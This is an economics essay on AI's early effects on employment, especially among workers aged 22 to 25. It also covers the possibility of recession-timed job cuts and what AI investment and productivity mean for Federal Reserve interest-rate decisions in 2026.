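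*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the latest update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), covers the period up to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers see no widespread job losses across the economy.

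The 19 per cent compares the change in young workers' employment in more and less exposed occupations. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of young workers fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others, which makes a gap of 19 per cent (0.89 ÷ 1.10 is about 0.81). Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the exposed jobs have disappeared. Some young people who might have become programmers may be working as nurses or electricians instead, which could disappoint them without adding to unemployment.

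Employers seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the kind of knowledge a job needs helps to explain the pattern. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures. It has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend more on practice and judgement. This fits Patel's view that AI is poor at learning on the job. Hiring fewer young workers could also cause a problem later, since people acquire that judgement by working as juniors. Each firm has a reason to save on trainees and hire experienced staff from its rivals, but if they all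 do this, there won't be enough experienced staff to hire.

#### Interest rates or AI?

The Fed began raising interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the payroll data do not show early effects of AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that their paper and one other found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Fed's move but before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reports that other critics blame remote work or earlier over-hiring by technology companies.

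Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity, and young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both. This is a reasonable test, but their measure of sensitivity is fairly coarse. It also doesn't separate young workers from older ones, which matters because a firm facing higher interest rates might stop hiring trainees first.

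In the same note, the researchers accept part of the criticism. A stricter version of their analysis adjusts for changes in each firm's total employment. A company-wide hiring freeze then no longer counts as an effect of AI, because it affects both exposed and less exposed jobs. With this adjustment, the decline for exposed young workers becomes notable only in 2024. Something other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier fall.

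Interest rates are a good explanation for the start of the decline but a weaker one for its continuation, because the gap kept widening through mid-2026, well after rates had peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which suggests that over-hiring by technology companies is not the main cause.

The stricter analysis has become less reliable, however. The November 2025 version gave a decline of 16 per cent, which isn't comparable with the 19 per cent. The analysis still shows a decline in the latest data, but the result depends more on the exact method. The gap also shrinks when the researchers allow for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI is a plausible cause of a good part of the decline since 2024, but nobody can yet say how much.

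### Why do other studies find so little?

Unemployment figures show almost no effect from AI. SIEPR divides workers into five groups by their exposure to AI. Unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed.

Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no sign that AI raised it further in the summer of 2026. The paper uses the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25, whose unemployment is nearly two points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year. Their unemployment in those months of 2026 did not jump compared with the four previous summers, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates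 or young people without degrees.

When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but again 2026 did not stand out. Their paper is the best evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate hiring this year, but it is weaker evidence against a slow decline, because a few months of survey answers from a narrow age group can easily miss a small change.

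The payroll and unemployment results can both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a research analyst but works in a coffee shop isn't counted as an analyst in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed.

Evidence from employers is also mostly reassuring. Only 5 per cent of firms in the Census survey reported any effect of AI on employment, and gains were as common as losses. A large Danish study linked workers' AI use to their job records and found changes in their tasks but not in their employment, hours or pay. SIEPR reports that employment at American firms grew by 10 per cent in the two years after they bought company-wide AI, but this may be largely because firms that were already growing had more money to spend on it.

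Companies that announce layoffs often blame AI. Snap, which owns Snapchat, cut about 1,000 jobs in April, 16 per cent of its staff, and Fortune lists it among technology companies that have used AI to justify layoffs. SIEPR notes that some of these companies may be correcting earlier over-hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI. Marc Andreessen has called AI a scapegoat, and said that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. If he is right about the date, most of these studies cover only a few months in which AI could have replaced many people.

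### What does shallow use mean for jobs?

In a 40-hour week, the average AI user spends about 6.4 hours using AI, so saving a fifth of that time frees about 1.3 hours. An employer would have to combine the savings of about 31 such users to equal the hours of one full-time job.

If AI saves a thirty-first of each employee's work, no single employee becomes redundant. But when someone leaves a large team, the others may be able to take over the work, so the employer needn't hire a replacement. Shallow use of AI would therefore reduce hiring before it led to layoffs, and would first hurt people looking for their first job. The payroll data show this pattern, although an ordinary slowdown in hiring would look similar.

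Using AI in 6.3 per cent of working hours across the economy, with the same saving, would free about 1.3 per cent of all hours. That equals roughly 2 million jobs, close to the higher estimates of jobs lost to Chinese imports. Job losses would reach that figure only if employers used all the saved time to cut jobs, and they haven't. The executives surveyed last winter put AI's effect on employment at almost exactly zero, and Fed staff describe its effects on the labour market as "small and somewhat mixed", though Carollo and colleagues expect most of the change to come later.

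One group can suffer a large loss even when the average loss is small. If workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations would normally make up 3 per cent of the workforce, a 19 per cent shortfall among them would equal less than 0.6 per cent of all jobs. If four-fifths of those affected found other work, unemployment would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a monthly report.

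The China shock was hard to see in national averages too. By EIG's measure, 82 per cent of American workers had no direct exposure to it, and national unemployment was below 5 per cent in 2006 and 2007, when many factory towns were in serious trouble. The harm to the young people concerned may also last. Barr noted that people who start their careers in a weak job market can earn less for years.

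### Could firms cut jobs in bursts?

If firms decide when to reorganise, they can spread job losses over many years, but they could also all cut jobs at the same time. Suppose AI will eventually remove 250,000 of the 1 million jobs in an occupation, and that 4 per cent of its workers retire or leave every year. Over ten years, employers could make all the cuts by not replacing workers who leave. If they made half of the cuts in a single year, only about 40,000 of the 125,000 could come from workers leaving. Employers would have to dismiss at least 85,000 people, who would all be looking for similar work at the same time.

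A recession could lead many firms to adopt AI at the same time, since they lose less output by interrupting work when orders are down. Managers may also find it easier to make unpopular changes when the company is losing money. All firms in an industry face these conditions at once, including those that had been putting off the change.

Earlier automation seems to have followed this pattern. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all of the decline in routine American jobs since the 1980s happened in economic downturns. Many of the lost jobs were in factories and construction, where employment falls in every recession, so the timing alone doesn't show that firms were automating. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn offer stronger evidence. They found that after the 2008 recession, employers in the worst-hit cities raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers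 elsewhere. The requirements stayed higher for years, and the increase came with more investment in equipment.

A recession also gives firms reasons to delay adopting AI. They have less cash to pay for it and less work for it to speed up. If the recession began with a collapse in AI investment, adoption might slow. A burst of job cuts is therefore more likely in an ordinary recession, in which AI stays cheap and keeps improving.

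Warsh said in October that nobody knew what AI would do to employment over the next 12 to 18 months, according to China Daily's *Fed chief warns of 'bumpy' AI ride as job impact unclear* (2026). Whether there is a recession in that time may matter more than how quickly AI improves. When Barr spoke in February, employers had created almost no new jobs for a year, but they were dismissing very few people. He called this a "delicate balance" that a negative shock could easily upset. Experienced office workers are fairly safe in such a market while they keep their jobs, but those who lost them in a burst of reorganisation would find few employers hiring.

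## What does the timing of AI's gains mean for interest rates?

The case for high interest rates now gets stronger the later AI's gains arrive. Companies' heavy spending on data centres is already adding to demand, but AI can increase what the economy is able to produce only once firms use it well. In early December 2026, with inflation well above the 2 per cent target, the Fed looked almost certain to raise rates for the second time in three months.

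### Demand rises first

A central bank sets interest rates with the next year or two in mind. An AI system that will raise output by 10 per cent in 2040 won't increase the supply of goods in 2027, but people who expect it may start spending now. Companies order chips and hire electricians to wire data centres, and households that own shares in AI companies feel richer and spend more. In *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, St. Louis Fed president Musalem (2026) compares the promise of AI to a "news shock", economists' term for news about the future that changes what people do today. Schneider reports that Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, also thinks AI affects demand and supply at different times.

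Suppose demand and supply start in balance, and this year data-centre building adds 1 per cent of GDP to demand while AI adds only 0.2 per cent to what the economy can supply. Demand then exceeds supply by 0.8 per cent of GDP. Either prices rise faster, or the Fed raises rates until people put off enough purchases of houses and cars to close the gap.

What happens next depends on adoption. In this table, building stays at its new level while AI's contribution to supply keeps growing. All figures are percentages of GDP, and a positive gap means demand exceeds supply.

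| Year | Extra demand | Extra supply, quick adoption | Gap | Extra supply, slow adoption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | +0.8 | 0.2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

If firms adopt AI quickly, demand falls below what the economy can produce in the third year, and the Fed can cut rates. If they adopt it slowly, demand is still above that level in the fourth year. AI might eventually raise output by 10 per cent in both cases, so knowing the eventual gain wouldn't help the Fed set rates in any of these years.

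The example is simpler than the real economy. Many of the chips come from abroad, so buying them adds less than their full price to demand for American workers and goods. People whose incomes AI raises will also spend some of the money, so the negative gaps in the example are too large. And building might not stay at its new level. If investors lost confidence in the third year and building fell back to its starting level, the gap on the slow path would also turn negative, at −0.6. The Fed might then have to cut rates even though most firms still hardly used AI.

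### How much of today's inflation comes from AI?

Prices rose 3.6 per cent in the year to September on the Fed's preferred measure, the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026). Excluding food and energy, they rose 3.1 per cent.

Fed governor Lisa Cook saw signs in May that AI investment was raising the prices of chips, software, construction labour, electricity and water. Companies had announced about $1.5 trillion of data-centre plans, she said in a speech quoted in Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

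Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed was less worried at first. Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation*, reported in June that she blamed inflation on tariffs and, after the Iran war began, on energy and food. She thought AI might hold prices down over five to ten years, but called this "not a pressing issue" for a central bank that works on a 12-month horizon.

By October, Daly saw a more immediate danger, that demand from AI could spread beyond the most advanced chips before supply caught up (Brown and Irwin, 2026, *SF Fed president*). Central banks usually ignore a brief jump in the price of one thing, such as oil, because higher interest rates would take effect only after the jump was over. She worried that AI could make the current price shock last too long for the Fed to ignore.

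Even so, AI spending is probably not the main cause of inflation. If we assume that each 1 per cent of excess demand adds 0.2 percentage points to inflation, the 0.8 per cent gap in the example adds 0.16 points, a tenth of the 1.6 points by which inflation exceeds the target. The effect could be larger where suppliers have no spare capacity, because extra orders, such as those for memory chips, then raise prices instead of output.

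The price rises are also broad. At Jackson Hole in August, Warsh divided the PCE index into its 199 components. Over the previous year, 54 per cent of the goods and services had risen in price by more than 3 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in the two decades before the pandemic. A shortage of chips and electricians can't easily explain such widespread increases. ABC News' *Fed minutes* (2026) reports that a "vast majority" of the 19 officials at the Fed's October meeting worried that inflation could persist even if petrol prices kept falling and the effects of tariffs and AI construction faded.

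### Why faster growth can raise interest rates

Even when supply catches up, interest rates may not return to their old level, because AI could also change the *neutral rate*. This is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Nobody can observe it directly.

A family that expects a much higher income in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. A company that expects new equipment to be very productive wants to buy more of it. With more borrowing and less saving, an interest rate that used to keep spending steady now stimulates it. In the simplest textbook model,

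*neutral rate* = *impatience* + *expected growth in income per person*

where *impatience* is the interest rate that would persuade people to save even if they expected no growth. An extra percentage point of expected growth raises the neutral rate by a full point in this model, though the effect may well be smaller in practice.

Paulson matched three productivity scenarios to plausible values for the Fed's interest rate in the long run. Subtracting the Fed's 2 per cent inflation target from her figures gives the neutral rate:

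| Long-run productivity growth | Fed's long-run interest rate | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5% a year, as in the 2010s | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| About 2.25% a year, after an AI surge of three to five years | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| Noticeably above 2.25% a year | 3.5% | 1.5% |

From the first row to the second, productivity growth rises by about 1 percentage point and the neutral rate by 0.6 points. Paulson doesn't know which row is right and expects that finding out will take years.

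Musalem explains that AI's effect on interest rates depends on whether it raises productivity once or keeps it growing faster. If people think a gain is temporary, they save some of the extra income, so the neutral rate can fall. Lower costs also reduce inflation, so the Fed may be able to cut rates. If people expect faster growth to last, they want to spend future income now. This extra demand can outweigh the lower costs, and then the Fed has to raise rates to prevent inflation.

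Warsh's most optimistic claim is that a steady supply of new ideas could keep growth well above its long-run average. The neutral rate would rise most under those conditions, so it is hard to argue that AI will both transform growth and bring lower rates.

#### How large are these effects?

A rule of thumb that the economist John Taylor published in 1993 gives a sense of scale:

*interest rate* = *neutral rate* + *inflation* + 0.5 × (*inflation* − 2) + 0.5 × *gap*

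The *gap* is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. With a neutral rate of 1.1 per cent, inflation of 3.1 per cent (leaving out food and energy) and the invented gap of 0.8 per cent, the rule gives

1.1 + 3.1 + 0.55 + 0.4 = 5.15

or just over 5 per cent. The Fed's actual rate in early December was between 3.75 and 4 per cent. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that economists don't understand the economy well enough to rely on a rule like this, and few people would want the Fed to follow it mechanically. It is more useful for comparing the influences on rates. The AI spending in the example adds 0.4 points, and moving from Paulson's lowest productivity scenario to her highest adds a full point. Inflation above the target adds 1.65 points, more than the other two together.

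#### What could lower the neutral rate?

Cook thinks AI may already have raised the neutral rate. In a speech on 24 February, published by the Federal Reserve (2026), she pointed out that companies were investing heavily in data centres and chips even though borrowing was expensive by the standards of the past 20 years. She added that the rise could reverse once the productivity gains arrived. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Jefferson says he is taking his policy cues from inflation* (2026), Jefferson thinks the rise could last, because companies may have to keep increasing their investment to match permanently faster productivity growth, which would raise borrowing costs across the economy.

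AI could also lower the neutral rate. If it replaces workers and shifts income towards shareholders, total saving may rise, because rich people save a larger share of their income. Musalem accepts this possibility. At Jackson Hole, Warsh raised the possibility that AI could need far less capital. That would also lower the neutral rate, because companies would borrow less to build data centres, and it would give Warsh a better argument for low rates than the one about productivity.

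### How Warsh's case has changed

Before he became chairman, Warsh based his case for lower rates on AI, which he called "the most productivity enhancing wave of our lifetimes — past, present and future", according to *The Daily Dish*, a newsletter from the think tank American Action Forum. The newsletter also reports that the University of Chicago's Clark Center polled 45 economists around the time of his nomination, and that almost 60 per cent expected AI to lower inflation and the neutral rate by less than 0.2 percentage points over the next two years.

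Warsh's argument could still be right for a time, because quick adoption leaves room for lower rates from the third year in the table of gaps. But he was arguing for cuts when firms were still near the start of the first year.

At Jackson Hole, Warsh presented AI's effects as open questions and did not make that argument. His evidence about AI mostly concerned demand. Investment in equipment and intangible assets, such as software, was growing by about 9 per cent a year, and he attributed more than half of this year's growth in business investment to the AI build-out. He said he would be "hard pressed" to call financial conditions restrictive, and that the Fed's main focus should be on prices. He wanted to be confident that underlying inflation was falling towards the target "clearly and at sufficient speed", and a productivity boom that might arrive in 2029 doesn't meet that standard.

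Warsh also explained why timing is so hard to judge. The Fed tries to keep demand in line with supply, but it can observe only how much people buy and produce. "We never see, and can only infer" what is happening to supply, he said. When software sales rise by 10 per cent, the Fed can't tell from the sales alone whether programmers have become more productive or customers have ordered more.

Warsh's silence on inflation at the San Francisco conference therefore isn't good evidence that he had stopped worrying about it. He had already said that he wanted "a quieter Fed" that gave fewer hints about its next decision, and that the task forces' recommendations would have no bearing on current policy. But Rugaber notes that many of Warsh's colleagues blamed data centres for faster price rises. A conference on AI's economic effects was an obvious place to discuss this, and leaving it out made those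 effects look more like a matter of future supply than they were in November 2026.

### What did Greenspan do in the 1990s?

Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman from 1987 to 2006, is the usual example of a central banker who trusted a productivity boom. In the late 1990s the economy seemed to be growing too fast to avoid causing inflation. Paulson recalls that at meeting after meeting, members of the rate-setting committee expected to have to raise rates soon. But Greenspan and his colleagues mostly held them steady. Inflation stayed low, unemployment fell, and official figures later showed that productivity had been growing quickly. Jefferson puts the contribution of computers, software and communications equipment to this growth at about three-quarters of a percentage point a year.

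Paulson and Musalem both think the Fed was right to wait, but neither thinks this justifies lower rates now. Greenspan declined to raise rates, which is different from cutting them. The Fed kept its rate above 5 per cent while core inflation fell from about 3 per cent towards 2, so the inflation-adjusted rate stayed above 3 per cent. In late 2026, with a rate of about 3.9 per cent and core inflation of 3.1 per cent, it was about 0.8 per cent. To match Greenspan's inflation-adjusted rate, the Fed would have to set its rate above 6 per cent. (This comparison is rough, since the neutral rate may have been higher then.)

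The Fed did cut rates in 1998, but Musalem attributes the cuts to financial crises in Asia and Russia and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Less than a year later, the Fed was raising rates again because the economy was overheating.

Greenspan also had help from expanding trade, improving government finances, and a recession in Asia that made oil and other commodities cheaper. Musalem says such forces are now absent or working in the opposite direction. Paulson points out that the Fed had already earned people's trust by defeating the inflation of the 1970s. Businesses that believe the Fed will keep inflation at 2 per cent are less likely to raise prices in anticipation of higher inflation. Warsh said at Jackson Hole that inflation had been elevated for 65 months, so the Fed now has less of that trust.

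Even at the time, Fed governor Larry Meyer and Richmond Fed president Al Broaddus drew the opposite conclusion, stressing that faster productivity growth should raise inflation-adjusted interest rates. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026) reports that simulations with the Fed's own model for its February 2000 meeting supported them. In those simulations, faster productivity growth increased demand more than supply in the short run, so rates had to rise sooner than they otherwise would have.

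The economists' message to Warsh further weakens the comparison with the late 1990s. By then, many American companies had learned to use computers well. If firms set the pace of AI adoption and most have hardly begun, 2026 may be closer to 1987, the year of Solow's remark about computers. A chairman expecting the computer boom in 1987 would have had to wait about eight years.

The Fed has also been too optimistic about productivity before. In the 1970s, Musalem says, its officials overestimated how fast productivity and the economy could grow, and blamed inflation on oil. They let inflation become established, and it took a severe recession to bring it down.

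### The December meeting

On 16 September the Fed's rate-setting committee, including Warsh, voted 12–0 to raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to between 3.75 and 4 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Decision Nears as Markets Price a Hold and December Hike* (2026). It was the first increase in three years. In October the committee voted 10–2 to leave the rate alone. The two dissenters, Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack, wanted another increase.

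The Fed's next rate decision was due on 9 December. Nearly all officials expected a quarter-point rise, but governor Christopher Waller wanted half a point because inflation was "headed in the wrong direction". According to International Business Times' *A Fed Rate Hike Is Widely Expected Next Week* (2026), all 93 economists in a Reuters poll expected a quarter-point rise, and 52 expected at least one more. A month earlier, a similar share had thought the December rise would be the last.

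The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter, but employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, according to Hamrick, who writes a newsletter on the economy. Unemployment fell only because fewer people were working or looking for work.

Because the two figures cover different months, rising output and falling employment could reflect either a productivity boom or an economy that was overheating in the summer and slowing down by November. Officials also usually revise both figures.

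### What would a policymaker who believed the economists do?

A Fed official who thought firms set the pace would treat AI mainly as a source of demand until there was evidence that firms were using it more intensively. To this official, a much better AI model would not be a reason to cut rates, and could be a reason to raise them if it led investors to order more chips.

Money and Banking suggests watching the share of working hours in which people use AI and AI's share of electricity consumption. Data on both are already available, and both differ greatly by 2030 between the paper's scenarios for AI. Hours are the better guide to supply, although they leave out agents that work unattended. Electricity use would include those agents, but it also rises when an AI company trains a model that no customer has used yet.

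Firms' complementary investment would give an earlier signal. The official could also compare industries that use AI heavily with those that don't. If labour costs per unit of output grew more slowly in the heavy users, AI would probably be adding to supply there. One quarter of data wouldn't be enough evidence, but a difference that lasted two years would be hard to dismiss.

But slow adoption doesn't always call for higher rates. It keeps demand ahead of supply for longer, but it also spreads the gains over more years, so the neutral rate should rise by less. If Paulson's ratio of 0.6 holds, an AI contribution that peaks at 1.4 percentage points a year could raise the neutral rate by about 0.8 points. The slower path in the earlier diffusion example, which peaks at 0.55 points, would raise it by about 0.3 points. The official would therefore expect rates to stay high for a few years and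 then settle a little above their old level.

Some people argue that the Fed should cut rates to speed up investment in AI, which would raise productivity and lower inflation later. Musalem thinks this requires "a lot of faith". A rate cut would also have little effect on adoption. If the return on money fell from 10 to 9 per cent, the firm in the earlier example would gain only $100,000 less by putting off its $10 million project for a year. It expected to save $3 million on the project by waiting, so cheaper borrowing would rarely persuade such a firm to adopt now. A cut would do more for companies that build data centres with borrowed money, but their spending adds to demand before it raises productivity.

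The official would also have to judge whether job losses were temporary or structural. Jefferson says monetary policy can help with a temporary fall in spending and employment, but not with the structural factors behind long-run employment. If insurers dismissed thousands of claims handlers at once, lower rates could stop the lost wages from causing further layoffs in shops and restaurants, but they couldn't retrain the claims handlers for other work, such as nursing. Barr warns that the two kinds of unemployment are hard to tell apart in real time, so the Fed could cut rates too much after a wave of reorganisation, or too little in a recession that looked like one.

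### Recognising a boom too late

Caution is risky if the economists are wrong or firms speed up, because a rise in productivity growth is hard to recognise at first. Williams, president of the New York Fed, calls this "the recognition problem". Productivity growth over 12 months has ranged from −2 to 7 per cent, around an average of just over 2, so a lasting change of one percentage point is easy to miss. Forecasters took several years to fully recognise the slowdown of the 1970s and the changes of the mid-1990s and mid-2000s.

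Williams finds that a simple formula comes close to the forecasters' behaviour:

*new estimate* = *old estimate* + *k* × (*latest growth* − *old estimate*)

*k* is small because most surprises are noise. Suppose the Fed thinks productivity grows by 1.5 per cent a year, true growth rises to 2.5 per cent, and *k* is 0.2 for each year of data. The Fed's estimate is 1.7 per cent after one year and only about 2.2 per cent after five. This slow adjustment is reasonable, because a larger *k* would make the Fed more likely to mistake noise for faster growth.

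In Williams's simulations, inflation falls more when people are slow to recognise that growth has sped up. Businesses' costs fall, but people don't yet expect to be richer and so don't spend much more. If everyone recognises the faster growth at once, inflation falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point. AI investors started spending even before the gains appeared in the data. So the Fed can't count on AI reducing inflation as much as an unexpected boom would.

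Early enthusiasm about AI reduces the harm done if the Fed underestimates growth in the economy's capacity. Suppose capacity grows by one percentage point a year more than the Fed thinks, and output keeps up with it. After three years, the Fed believes output is 3 per cent above capacity when the two are equal. If it follows Taylor's rule, it sets rates 1.5 points too high. But if households and investors already expect the boom, the neutral rate may have risen by 0.6 points without the Fed noticing, so rates are only about 0.9 points too high. Falling inflation would normally alert the Fed to its mistake by then, but higher tariffs or energy prices could hide the fall.

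A rate almost a percentage point too high would mean fewer new houses, less investment and higher unemployment for no benefit. Young people looking for a first job would be among the worst affected. Musalem would still restrain demand now and cut rates later if the gains appear. St. Louis Fed staff put the probability that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth at 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and he wants stronger evidence than that.

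With inflation at 3.6 per cent, he has the better argument. If the Fed cut rates early and the gains came late, it could lose the trust that let Greenspan wait. But Paulson says she would be more patient with a surge in growth if inflation were at the target. If inflation fell close to 2 per cent and the share of working hours in which people use AI were growing fast, the Fed would have good reason to stop raising rates, and perhaps to cut them, before the productivity figures confirmed a boom.
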